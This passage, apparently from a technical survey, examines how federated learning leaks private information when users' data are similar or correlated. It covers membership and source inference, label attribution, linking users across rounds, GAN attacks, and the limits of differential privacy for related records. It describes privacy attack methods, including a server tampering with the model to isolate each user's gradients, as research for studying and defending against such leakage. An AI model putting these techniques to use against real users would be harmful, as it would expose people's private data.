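The $1/N$ bound describes how well the sum hides one independent user among others. A simple calculation, which does not come from any of these papers, shows what happens when users share something. In one direction of the gradient, let each user's update be

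$$x_i = s + u_i,$$

where the shared part $s$ is the same for all users and has variance 0.1, and the individual part $u_i$ has variance 1. All parts are independent and follow bell curves. The sum is $Ns + \sum_i u_i$. Its variance is $0.1N^2$ from the shared part and $N$ from the individual parts, so the shared part grows faster as users join. The information in the sum is then

$$I(u_1;\text{sum}\mid s)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{N}{N-1}, \qquad I(s;\text{sum})=\tfrac12\log_2(1+0.1N).$$

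The table gives both in bits. Its last column shows how much the sum reveals about one user's whole update, $s + u_1$.

| Users | Individual part, if the server knows the shared part | Shared part | One user's whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.076 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.037 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 1.29 | 0.083 |

Increasing the number of users from 2 to 50 cuts the information about the individual part of a user's update to about a thirtieth, but increases the information about the shared part tenfold. The leakage about a whole update no longer falls as $1/N$ and never drops below 0.069 bits, however many users join, because the sum always reveals the part that the user shares with the rest.

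Whether that matters depends on what the users share. Federated learning is supposed to find common patterns, such as what a face looks like, and nobody loses privacy if the server learns those. But if the users are 50 guests at a birthday party who all photographed the same child, the child belongs to the shared part, and each extra phone makes the child easier to recognise. If only one phone holds photos of the child, the child belongs to that user's individual part. Even if all 20 photos in that user's batch show the child's face, so that averaging over the batch preserves it, adding other users' updates helps to hide it.

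### Treating other users' updates as noise

Mutual information describes average leakage, so researchers have also asked whether a sum can meet the stricter standard of differential privacy. In the version that Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024) use in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, a user might send either of two updates, $x$ or $x'$, and the server sees a result $M$. For every pair of updates and every set $E$ of possible results, the system must satisfy

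$$P[M(x)\in E] \le e^{\epsilon}\,P[M(x')\in E] + \delta.$$

If $\delta$ is zero and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, no result is more than about 11% more likely under one update than under the other. If $\epsilon$ is 7, a result could be about 1,100 times as likely under one as under the other. A nonzero $\delta$ allows small exceptions to these limits.

Systems usually meet this standard by adding random noise. Ngo and colleagues ask whether the other users' updates can serve as the noise instead. They prove that the sum of the others approaches a bell curve as their number grows, provided that they are independent and no single update is too large. The users do not need identical distributions. How easily the server can tell $x$ from $x'$ then depends on

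$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x-x')^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-x')},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the other users' sum. This is the distance between the two candidates, measured against how much the other users vary in the same direction.

For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ other users, the worst-case $\Delta$ is at least $2\sqrt{d/n}$ if users can send any update up to a certain length. Even at $\Delta = 1$, the server can identify the right candidate about 69% of the time. Keeping the worst-case $\Delta$ at or below 1 for a model with 7,850 parameters would take at least 31,400 other users.

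Ngo and colleagues then tested the attack by simulating 100 users with US census records or handwritten digits, and had 60, 70 or 90 of them train a one-layer network in a single round of FedAvg. The server could simulate typical updates to estimate their mean and covariance, and had to choose between two candidate updates that were especially easy to tell apart. On the census data, with a model of only 210 parameters, it could keep both its false positive and false negative rates at about 0.5%. Training with 90 users instead of 60 made little difference.

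The attack worked even better when users' data differed. On the digits, dividing the classes unevenly with a Dirichlet parameter of 1 lowered both error rates, because the two candidate updates were further apart. The measured $\epsilon$ reached the highest value that 5,000 trials could detect, about 7.2, so the true value may be higher. This is more direct evidence on heterogeneity than the mutual-information tests, though it concerns the worst case, in which the server already had both candidate updates and only had to choose between them. That is far easier than reconstructing a photo.

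These results are compatible with the $1/N$ bound. With 60 users, the second term of the bound is only 0.012 bits per direction, but over 7,850 directions that could add up to about 95 bits, and choosing between two candidates takes only one bit.

Dependence between users' updates can make their sum reveal more or less about each update. Ngo and colleagues describe independent users as the best case for privacy, on the grounds that dependence makes the sum reveal more. This happens in the shared-part example, where a whole update leaks 0.083 bits among 50 users instead of 0.015. But if two users' updates always cancelled each other exactly, their sum would reveal nothing.

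Grining and Klonowski had earlier derived explicit guarantees for exact sums, including sums of dependent data. Each user contributes one number, and the attacker knows the distributions but not the values. For independent users, who may have different distributions, their guarantee is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta_s^2\ln n}{n\sigma^2}},$$

where $\Delta_s$ is the most that one user can change the sum and $\sigma^2$ is the users' average variance. A separate formula gives $\delta$. If 10,000 people each answer a yes-or-no question as if by tossing a coin, $\epsilon$ is 0.06 and $\delta$ is 0.03. That $\delta$ is weak, since analysts usually want it to be well below one divided by the number of users.

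For dependent users, the guarantee requires a limit on how many people's values can depend on any one person's. If the 10,000 people come in groups of ten who always give the same answer, the formula gives a $\delta$ greater than 1, which guarantees nothing. The sum may still be reasonably private, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The theorem also covers only single numbers, while an update has thousands or millions of entries.

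### When summing alone gives differential privacy

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024), by three of the researchers behind the $1/N$ bound, requires protection for every record even if all the users' datasets are fixed. The only randomness left is in how each user samples records for a batch, so this test is stricter than that of Ngo and colleagues, who also counted the server's uncertainty about other users' data as randomness.

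Zhang and colleagues prove that the sum can protect a record only if changing that record never produces a gradient outside the span of all the other gradients. Otherwise, the change can move the sum in a direction that was impossible before, and the server can detect it. This generalises the example of the fourth user. It also suggests that an unusual record among similar ones is the hardest to protect, since the others' gradients span few directions.

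Ordinary batch sampling fails the test even if the span is large enough. A phone with a fixed set of photos can produce only a limited number of batch averages, so the sum can take only a limited number of values. Replacing one photo generally makes possible a sum that could not have occurred before.

Zhang and colleagues obtain a guarantee if users limit the length of each record's gradient and give every record a random weight drawn from a normal distribution, instead of picking a batch. The bound on $\epsilon$ depends on the sum, over all users, of the variance of each user's update in the direction where it varies least. More users and more varied updates both improve the guarantee. A user with near-duplicate photos adds little to the sum, because the photos' gradients point in almost the same direction and the update varies little in other directions.

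In a modern network, that smallest variance is usually zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments on mutual information, 50 users held 1,000 images each, and the convolutional network had 82,554 parameters. The gradients from these 50,000 images could span at most 50,000 directions, so at least 32,554 directions had no randomness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users will almost always have to add their own noise to get differential privacy.

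The guarantee can still hold if all possible gradients, including that of any replacement record, stay within a smaller set of directions in which every user's update varies. This is plausible because the gradients of large networks tend to settle into a few directions during training. But the server would have to inspect users' individual gradients to check this, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

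## Experiments: linking labels and records to particular users

A server can learn more about users when their data differ. If ten hospitals treated the same mix of patients and used the same scanners, finding out which diagnoses each hospital holds would reveal little, because the answer would be nearly the same for all ten. The server would also struggle to tell which hospital had supplied a particular scan, or whether two unsigned updates came from the same hospital. If one of the hospitals specialises in cancer, the answers to all three questions become useful to an attacker, for example because a patient whose scan came from that hospital probably has cancer.

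### Assigning a record to the user with the lowest loss

Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, introduced an attack that tries to identify which user a training record belongs to. The attacker is a passive server that receives each user's update separately. It already has the record and knows that some user trained on it, perhaps from a membership inference attack, which infers whether a record was in the training data. The server runs the record through each user's updated model and picks the user whose model has the lowest loss (the smallest error) on it.

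The reasoning is that training on a record lowers the model's loss on it. With $K$ equally likely users, Hu and colleagues derive the probability that user $u$ holds record $z$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_{\text{without}}(z)-\ell_u(z)}{\gamma}-\log(K-1)\right)\right], \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\ell_u(z)$ is the loss of the user's model on the record, $\ell_{\text{without}}(z)$ is the typical loss of a model trained without it, and $\gamma$ describes how random the training is. The expectation averages over who might hold the other records. If all the local models behave alike, the two losses are equal and the probability is $1/K$, the same as a random guess. With ten users, this is 10%, and it rises to 45% if the user's loss is lower by $2\gamma$.

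This formula's baseline is the loss of a model trained on the same user's other records. The server can't compute that loss, so the attack compares users with one another instead. This matters when users' data differ, because a user who holds only pictures of deer will have a low loss on any picture of a deer, including another user's.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, extended the attack to FedSGD. The server takes one step along each user's gradient $g_u$ separately and compares the resulting losses. For a small step of size $\eta$,

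$$\ell(z;\,w-\eta g_u)\approx \ell(z;w)-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;w)\cdot g_u,$$

so the lowest loss belongs to the user whose gradient best lines up with the record's own gradient. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) describes a related rule for networks trained on graphs, which assigns a record to the user whose uploaded gradient is closest to it.

The approximation implies that similarity within a batch makes it easier to find people who photograph the same child, but harder to tell which of them took a particular photo. Suppose a parent's batch holds 20 photos, including the target photo, and their gradients all have length one. If the photos are unrelated, the target photo contributes 0.05 to the alignment and the others contribute about nothing. If all 20 show the same child and their gradients have pairwise cosines of 0.9, the alignment is 0.905, so the parent is much easier to distinguish from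 strangers. But a grandparent with 20 other photos of the child, equally similar to the target photo, would have an alignment of 0.900.

### How much the record itself contributes

Hu and colleagues simulated ten users and tried to trace 100 training records from each back to the user who held them. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table gives success rates in percent under FedAvg for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records. An epoch is one pass through the user's data.

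| Dirichlet alpha | Digits, 1 epoch | Purchase, 1 epoch | CIFAR-10, 1 epoch | CIFAR-10, 10 epochs | Always naming the class's main holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 51.1 | 11 |
| 1 | 23.7 | 31.4 | 26.3 | 55.8 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 58.4 | 67.1 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 66 |

The last column is a calculation for an attacker who ignores everything about a record except its class and always names the user with the most records of that class. It was not part of the experiment. The calculation assumes that each class is split among the ten users with the full weight alpha for each, and that the targets are a random sample of all the records. Taking 100 targets from every user instead would lower the figures somewhat, because users with little data rarely hold the most records of any class.

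With one local epoch and noticeable skew, the attack did about as well as this imaginary attacker. It named the right user more than half the time at alpha = 0.1, which is real leakage. But this doesn't necessarily mean that the models memorized individual records, since a server that had counted each user's labels could have done much the same.

The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from users whose data hardly differ. On CIFAR-10 at alpha = 100, the attack's success rate rose from 16.6% after one local epoch to 47.8% after five and 51.1% after ten, and differences in the classes users held can't explain that rise. Hu and colleagues attribute the attack's success to overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and say that differences between users are the main cause of overfitting. In this experiment, however, repeated local training was enough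 to raise the success rate without large differences between users.

More training doesn't always help the attacker. On the digits at alpha = 0.1, the attack's success rate fell from 58.4% after one epoch to 42.3% after ten. Hu and colleagues suspect that the extra training also made each local model better at recognising other users' digits, which narrowed the gap in loss.

The lowest figures deserve some caution because each is the best of 20 training rounds. An attacker guessing at random in every round would reach about 11.8% in the best one, so the 12.1% for digits at alpha = 100 is barely above chance.

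Hiding the model parameters gives only limited protection. In a third version of the attack, users share just their predictions on a public dataset, and the server trains a substitute model to imitate each user's predictions. At alpha = 0.1, this version still succeeded 40% to 47% of the time.

An active server can widen the gap in loss. In *Where Does This Data Come From?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had the server worsen the shared model's performance on the target record before sending the model out. Local training restores that performance for the user who holds the record, but mostly not for the others. The attack also averages the loss over altered copies of the record, such as rotated or cropped versions. On the digits at alpha = 0.1, the two changes together raised success from 42.3% to 63.7%. Most of the gain came from the averaging, which reached 60.1% alone and which a passive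 server could also do.

The same experiments support the idea that the attack depends on local models drifting apart. FedProx, a training method that penalises local models for moving away from the shared model, limited the active attack to 42.3% on the digits. These figures are averages, and the risk varies between users. *FinP*, a framework for spreading that risk more fairly, is based on the observation that people with unusual attributes or behaviour are often the most exposed to source inference.

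### Attributing labels in a sum of updates

Source inference requires the server to see each user's update separately, because from a sum of updates it can count labels only for the whole group. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested two of the passive methods described earlier, iLRG and LLG, on the summed gradients of five users with 1,024 records each. iLRG gave the right count for 98.5% of classes on ImageNet, but only 30.3% on CIFAR-100, 24.5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on handwritten digits. LLG gave the right count for fewer than 10% of classes on every dataset.

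Wang and colleagues blame repeated labels for iLRG's failures. The scoring probably also contributes, since it credits only exact counts. The group's 5,120 records include about five per class on ImageNet but about 512 per class on the digits. To get a count exactly right, the server must estimate the class's share of the records to within 0.01 percentage points. A server that reported 505 sevens instead of 512 would fail this test despite having a very accurate estimate of the group's composition.

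When class skew is so strong that only one user holds a class, the group's count for that class is also that user's count, as in the earlier example of a disease that only one hospital treats. Skew also helps the server link records to users in less extreme cases if it already roughly knows each user's class mix. With ten users and the assumptions used in the last column of the table above, assigning each record to the user who holds the most records of its class would be correct for about 66% of records at alpha = 0.1, but only 11% at alpha = 100.

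The server could also compare rounds, because it usually knows who took part in each one. Suppose rounds that include a certain hospital average 34 cancer scans, and rounds where another hospital takes its place average 4. The first hospital contributes about 30 more cancer scans than its typical replacement. This works only if the hospital's mix of patients is unusual and stays fairly stable. Wang and colleagues drew each user's batch at random from the training set, so their experiments don't test either route.

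Their own attack gets around the problem by tampering with the model. The server sends each user a version in which one layer ignores its input and outputs a constant. Every record of user $u$ then reaches the final layer as the same list of numbers $e_u$, which the server knows in advance. The summed weight gradient for class $k$ becomes

$$\sum_u g_k^{u}\, e_u,$$

where $g_k^u$ is the bias gradient that user $u$ would have sent alone. If the lists $e_u$ are linearly independent, the server can solve for each $g_k^u$ and count that user's labels. The attack recovered every count correctly in these tests. It doesn't rely on skew, but skew determines how much the answer reveals. If every user has nearly the same class mix, a user's count says little that the group's count didn't.

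Without secure aggregation, the server can track one user's updates over many rounds. *Fed-Listing* (2026) describes an attack on graph networks that collects a user's final-layer gradients from each round and infers what share of the user's data belongs to each class. The attacker first trains an inference model on simulated federations, including some in which each user has only one class. *Whispers of Data* (2025) notes that such proportions can reveal the preferences of a person or institution, even if the attacker never identifies a record.

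### Recognising the same user again

Removing names from the updates may not make them anonymous. In *Understanding and Controlling User Linkability in Decentralized Learning* (2018), Orekondy, Oh and colleagues found that a user's updates are distinctive enough to match with other data from the same user. Their attacks did 20 to 175 times better than chance. Among 1,000 candidates, for example, 20 times chance would be a success rate of only 2%, though 175 times chance would be 17.5%.

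Later work tests systems that remove users' names from their updates. In the shuffle model, a trusted intermediary puts the updates in random order before the server sees them. *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi, 2026) assumes that the server has a small sample of data resembling the target user's. A drug company, for example, might know some of a hospital's patients. The server tests every anonymous model on this sample and attributes the most accurate one to the target. It can then run source inference as before.

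With ten users, CIFAR-100 and alpha = 0.1, source inference succeeded about 78% of the time even after this shuffling. If the users' data had the same distribution, all the models should do about equally well on the sample, so the server would have little evidence of which user it came from.

Athanasiou and colleagues then shuffled each parameter separately, so that the server received ten values for every parameter but no complete model. Their attack starts from the average model and goes through the final layer's parameters one at a time, choosing whichever of the ten values works best on the sample. On CIFAR-10 at alpha = 0.1, source inference accuracy fell from 50% to 28%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

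Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026), in *IntraShuffler*, study a system in which each user adds random noise to the update and chooses how much. The server knows each update's noise level because it gives noisier updates less weight. They argue that the main source of leakage is structure in the gradient that is specific to a user and persists from round to round. Their attack has three steps:

- A neural network, trained on artificial pairs of clean and noisy gradients, removes some of the noise.
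- A second network, the surrogate model, predicts a coarse property of the user's data from the cleaned gradient. For electricity records, this might be whether a household is active mainly by day or by night.
- The server compares cleaned gradients from different rounds and links each to its nearest match by cosine similarity.

The experiments used three electricity datasets and CIFAR-10, with 200 users, 20 of whom took part in each round. Removing noise from the gradients raised the share of updates that the server correctly matched to users from 18% to 76%, even though the denoised gradients had a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to the true ones. A server may therefore be able to identify a household from gradients that are too inaccurate to reconstruct its readings.

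The IntraShuffler defence groups users with similar noise levels and randomly swaps each parameter's values among the users in each group. The group's total stays the same, so the server can still update the model. The main measure is surrogate inference accuracy, the share of cases in which the surrogate model predicts the right property. It was 0.78 with noise but no shuffling, 0.69 when the intermediary shuffled whole updates, and 0.33 with IntraShuffler.

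Whether an accuracy of 0.33 is good depends on the number of possible answers. With three equally common groups, random guessing would achieve the same accuracy. With two, as in the day and night example, 0.33 would be worse than a coin toss, and an attacker could reach 0.67 by reversing every prediction. The measure also covers only coarse properties, so an accuracy of 0.78 doesn't mean that the server identified 78% of the users or recovered any of their records.

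Riya and colleagues also argue that nobody could reassemble the shuffled updates, since four users and 10,000 parameters allow about $10^{6021}$ combinations. The number of combinations alone is weak evidence, because the attack by Athanasiou and colleagues picks one parameter at a time rather than searching all the combinations. A better argument is that this earlier attack relied on a sample of the target's data and on updates without noise, and the attacker in Riya and colleagues' experiments has neither.

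Their explanation of the leakage is plausible, but these comparisons vary the noise and the shuffling, not how much the users differ. A household's updates might resemble one another because its habits are distinctive or because it trains on the same records every time. Giving each household fresh records in every round would distinguish these explanations. If the server could still link the updates, the resemblance would come from the household's habits.

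### When an attack recognises the hospital instead of the patient

Differences between users can also make an attack look better than it is. To score a membership inference attack, researchers mix records from the training data (members) with records the model never saw (non-members) and test how well the attack tells them apart. *Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in heterogeneous-data setups* (van Dartel, Damie and Hahn, 2025) showed that the score depends heavily on where the non-members come from.

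One experiment used data from about 900 heart patients at four hospitals in the United States, Switzerland and Hungary. The model was trained on patients from one hospital, and the attacker prepared with data from another. The attack then tried to distinguish members, whose records were in the training data, from non-members. When the non-members came from the same hospital as the members, the attack was right 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When they came from a third hospital, its accuracy rose to 91.2%. This explains why *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2023), by Humphries, Oya and colleagues, had earlier reported accuracies of up to 90% on the same data.

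The next table compares the measured accuracy with the accuracy calculated for a hypothetical attacker who always recognises patients from the training hospital but cannot tell which of them the model trained on.

| Non-members from a third hospital | Measured accuracy | Recognising only the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 50% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 57.8% | 75% |
| 75% | 70.2% | 87.5% |
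| All | 91.2% | 100% |

Every measured score is below what an attacker could achieve by recognising the hospital, so none of them shows that the attacker could identify an individual patient's record. Van Dartel and colleagues suggest calling this easier task "distribution membership" inference. It can still harm people, because learning that a model was trained at a cancer clinic reveals something about everyone whose records resemble that clinic's. But a high score on this task is a poor estimate of the risk that an attacker can confirm that a particular patient's record was in the training data.

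In federated learning, the non-members may be other users' training records. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from records that no user holds. Without any defence, a user's own records are harder to tell from other users' records than from records that no user holds, because the shared model has learned from both users' data. When only some users adopted a defence, their records became harder to tell from records that no user holds but easier to tell from those of undefended users, so a test with only one kind of non-member would have detected only one of these changes.

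Source inference needs a similar control. A researcher could give the server scans from each hospital that were not used in training. If the attack assigned these to the right hospital as often as it did the training scans, it would be relying on general features of each hospital's patients.

### When a class contains one person

Recognising a class can be enough to expose a person. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) gives an early example, in which the attacker is another user who sees only the shared model. The attacker trains an image generator until the shared model assigns its images to the victim's class. The attacker also trains on the generated images under a false label, which disturbs the shared model. The victim's next updates correct this and reveal more about the class.

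The attack's generator learns what a typical member of a class looks like. For a class called "dog", it would produce a generic dog. In a face-recognition task where each class was one person, it produced recognisable faces. Melis, Song and colleagues noted in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2019) that the results resemble the training data only when the members of a class are alike.

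Both kinds of non-IID data contribute to the exposure. The photos within the class resemble one another, so a typical image looks like the person. The attacker can connect that face to one user because no other user has photos in the class.

Secure aggregation would not necessarily prevent this, because the attacker in the 2017 experiments used only the shared model, which every user receives. A server could also get a class's average features from the class sums of an untrained network, as described earlier. If only one phone has photos labelled with a child's name, that average comes only from that phone's photos, however many users take part.

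Later attacks target a particular user even when several users share a class. In *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict both an image's class and the user it came from, then used it to steer the generator towards one user's data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a newer version in which a malicious user generates imitations of other users' medical images. These resemble the other users' data in general, which is different from recovering a particular scan.

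One person's records may also be spread over several users. A patient might have scans at three hospitals, each of which takes part in training as one user. Source inference is poorly suited to this case because Hu and colleagues assume that every record has a single owner, and the lowest-loss rule always attributes a record to one user.

In *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022), Suri, Kanani and colleagues tested whether an attacker can tell if any of a person's data was used in training, wherever it was stored. The attacker has other examples of that person's data but not the exact training records. They found the attacks effective on real data, then varied the data, the model and the federation in several hundred artificial set-ups to see what affects the risk. The resemblance among one person's records helps the attacker here, because a model that has learned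 from some of a patient's scans may also do unusually well on a new scan from that patient.

In *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2025) went on to look for every user that holds a given person's data. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists a loss-based attack that researchers scored by "subject inference accuracy" on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Clothing pictures don't belong to identifiable people, so the "subjects" in such a test are artificial. A test on patients would need comparison patients from the same hospitals with the same illnesses, or the attacker might again score well by recognising the hospital.

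## Defences and differential privacy when records are correlated

Similar records are hard to separate, so a user might try to gain privacy by making each batch more uniform. In *Mixing Gradients in Neural Networks as a Strategy to Enhance Privacy*, Eloul, Silavong and colleagues (2024) proposed doing this by giving each batch only records with the same label. A more common defence is to add random noise to the gradient. Differential privacy adds a formal privacy guarantee to this approach, but when data are correlated, its value depends on whether it covers one record or all of a user's records.

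### Batches with identical labels

As described earlier, dividing a class's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a weighted sum of the final layer's inputs. If an untrained model has a thousand classes and a batch holds 20 records, each with a different label, the record that belongs to the class has a weight of about 1.02 and each of the others about −0.001, so the ratio is almost an exact copy of that record's input. If all 20 records belong to the class, each has a weight of 0.05, and the ratio is the average of their inputs.

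Eloul and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits and on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of photos of 5,749 people in which each person is a class. Direct division recovered faces with a very small error when labels differed, but the error was about as large as the information itself when they matched.

Eloul and colleagues then ran three versions of gradient matching on a one-layer classifier, using batches of up to six digits. They counted an attack as successful if at least one recovered image stood out from noise. For batches of four and six, attacks rarely succeeded when the labels were identical, and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. They explain that the server combines updates from many users, so the model still learns from a mixture of labels in each round. By contrast, they found that stopping direct division required noise with a standard deviation above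 0.01, and they expected that much noise to harm training drastically.

The defence was weaker on convolutional networks. It reduced data recovery from LeNet, but by less as the number of filters grew, because each filter gives the attacker more equations without adding unknowns. The researchers expect large residual networks to be even more vulnerable.

These results fit the earlier finding that gradient matching does worse when images share a label. Under this defence, however, the server can still read the batch's label, which in LFW identifies a person, and compute the class average, which might be a recognisable face. The tests compared each recovered image with one original, so a blurred but recognisable average could count as a failed attack.

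Using batches in which every record has the same label also doesn't prevent attacks that isolate unusual records, and it may make a user's rarest records easier to recover. If a phone holds nineteen photos labelled "child" and one labelled "letter", the letter must be in a batch by itself, and a batch of one is the easiest to invert. The user would have to leave the letter out of training or give up the defence for that batch.

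### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train with differential privacy limits each record's influence and then hides what remains. The phone computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record and clips it, which means shortening it if it is longer than a chosen limit $c$. It then adds random noise to the sum:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \sigma c\,\xi\right).$$

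Here $\xi$ is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. Without clipping, an unusual photo's gradient could be too large for a fixed amount of noise to hide.

Gradients from similar photos can still produce a large sum. With $c = 1$ and $\sigma = 5$, a single photo changes the sum by at most one, which is a fifth of the noise's standard deviation in any direction. Twenty unrelated photos with gradients of length one produce a sum of length about 4.5. If the gradients have pairwise cosines of 0.9, the sum has length about 19, or nearly four standard deviations. The noise hides each photo well, but a server that knew which direction to check could probably detect what the photos have in common.

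The protection also depends on who adds the noise. Noise that the server adds after receiving the updates protects users from people who later see the model, but not from the server. To protect themselves from the server, users must add noise before sending their updates, and secure aggregation can reduce how much each user has to add.

### One photo or everything on the phone

Differential privacy limits how much the probability of any result can change between two neighbouring datasets. Neighbouring datasets differ by one record under record-level privacy, and by all of one user's records under user-level privacy. The same value of $\epsilon$ therefore gives a much stronger guarantee at the user level.

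Under a record-level guarantee with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, adding or removing one photo can make a result at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as likely. An attacker who was 50% sure that the photo was in the batch could become at most about 62% sure.

If the batch holds twenty photos of one child, hiding the child's presence means making a batch with all twenty photos hard to distinguish from a batch with none. Removing the photos one at a time multiplies the bound by $e^{0.5}$ at each step, so after twenty steps it is

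$$e^{20 \times 0.5} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000.$$

The guarantee for the child is therefore only $\epsilon = 10$, which would allow the same attacker to become 99.995% sure. A nonzero $\delta$ also grows, for example from 0.00001 for one photo to 0.34 for twenty.

The 22,000 figure is a worst-case bound, so a particular attack may learn far less. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that the information leaked can be noticeably smaller than $\epsilon$ when the dataset has high entropy, meaning its contents are very uncertain. Twenty near-duplicates have much lower entropy than twenty unrelated photos, so there is less reason to expect their leakage to be noticeably smaller than $\epsilon$.

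### Whether differential privacy assumes independent records

Records belonging to different people can also depend on each other. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Kifer and Machanavajjhala challenged the popular claim that differential privacy needs no assumptions about how data are generated. They argued that limiting what an attacker can infer about someone's participation requires such assumptions. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) traces the later debate, including a 2012 paper in which Kifer and Machanavajjhala said they had proved that differential privacy "assumes independence between records".

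Suppose ten people share a house, and a contagious illness infects either all of them or none. An analyst publishes the number of ill people after adding Laplace noise with a scale of 2, the standard choice for a record-level guarantee of $\epsilon = 0.5$. This noise would hide a difference of one person quite well, but here the true count is either 0 or 10. An attacker can guess whether Alice, one of the ten, is ill by checking whether the published number exceeds 5, and will be right about 96% of the time.

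Defenders of differential privacy reply that Alice's own record contributed very little to the attacker's success. If she had withheld it, the true count would have been 0 or 9, and the attacker would still have been right about 95% of the time. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) explains that differential privacy measures the privacy loss caused by a person's own contribution and, by design, does not capture everything that others' data reveal about that person.

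Both sides agree that differential privacy limits the effect of changing one record, however the records depend on one another. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025) therefore goes too far in calling the guarantee meaningful only for independent records. But a user told that the system protects "each record" may reasonably expect it to stop an attacker from learning what the record contains, and it may not do so when records are dependent.

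The reply works well for Alice, because nine other people supplied the rest of the evidence, but less well for a parent whose phone holds twenty photos of one child. The parent contributed all twenty, so the privacy loss from the photos together results from the parent's own participation. A record-level guarantee limits that loss only through the group privacy bound, which is much weaker.

### Stating how records may depend on one another

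One response is to protect against every possible form of dependence. Kifer and Machanavajjhala defined free-lunch privacy, which requires the result to have nearly the same distribution for any two datasets, however different. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention* shows that this limits leakage about each record whatever the data's distribution. But a model can't learn much if it must come out nearly the same whatever data it learns from. In 2014, Kifer and Machanavajjhala wrote that guarantees without assumptions offer little more than "releasing nothing at all".

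They proposed Pufferfish privacy as a compromise. *IHP “Nexus” Workshop on Privacy and Security* (2016), a summary of a research meeting, describes its two ingredients. The analyst lists the secrets to hide and the distributions that the data might plausibly follow. For every distribution $\theta$ on the list, every pair of secrets $s$ and $s'$ to be kept indistinguishable, and every set $E$ of possible results, the published result $M$ must satisfy

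$$P[M \in E \mid s, \theta] \le e^{\epsilon}\, P[M \in E \mid s', \theta].$$

In the house of ten, the secrets are "Alice is ill" and "Alice is not ill". If the list includes the case where everyone falls ill together, changing the secret changes the count by ten, so the noise needs a scale of 20 instead of 2. The attacker's guess would then be right about 61% of the time instead of 96%. If the analyst had assumed that housemates fall ill independently, a scale of 2 would have satisfied the definition but left Alice exposed, because the guarantee covers only the cases on the list.

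For photos, the secret might be whether a certain child appears in the batch, and the list would have to allow for all twenty photos showing that child. This would require about as much noise as user-level privacy. Pufferfish could help more with video or location traces, where dependence often weakens over time. In a comment on *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Kamalika Chaudhuri described an algorithm for Bayesian networks, which model the direct dependencies between variables. Such a network can represent that one frame reveals a lot about the next but little about a frame an hour later.

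The post introduces a related definition, dependent differential privacy, which adjusts the noise to the strength of the correlation. *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* reviews several other methods that do the same. All of them need a reliable estimate of that correlation, which is hard to get if only the phone's owner can see the photos.

### Membership inference when training records are related

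Humphries and colleagues tested how well membership inference works against models trained with differential privacy on related records. They measured each attack's advantage, which is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The advantage is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Van Dartel and colleagues later re-examined the study's heart-patient results.

For independent records, Humphries and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most

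$$\frac{e^{\epsilon}-1+2\delta}{e^{\epsilon}+1},$$

which is about 0.46 at $\epsilon = 1$ when $\delta$ is tiny. The proof relies on the rest of the training data having the same distribution whether or not the record in question is a member. If records are related, this step fails, because knowing that one record is a member changes what the others are likely to be. In the extreme case of $n$ identical records, the only bound left on the likelihood ratio is $e^{n\epsilon}$, the same calculation as for the twenty photos.

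The experiments used fully connected networks trained in one place, so they don't test federated learning or leakage from gradients. The attackers could query the finished model and used standard attacks not designed to exploit dependence between records. In the most extreme test, Humphries and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to split census records into two dissimilar groups. They trained on 10,000 records from one group and drew the non-members from the other. At $\epsilon = 1$ and above, the attackers' advantage was close to 1, far above the bound for independent records.

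Milder dependence had more varied effects. In another test, the model predicted people's incomes, and the non-members were half men and half women. Training only on women with $\epsilon = 0.01$, normally a very strong guarantee, exposed members about as much as training on an even mixture with no privacy protection. Training mostly on men sometimes made the attack less accurate than guessing. This happened because the attack labels records with a low error as members, and the model predicted women's incomes more accurately even when it had trained only on men.

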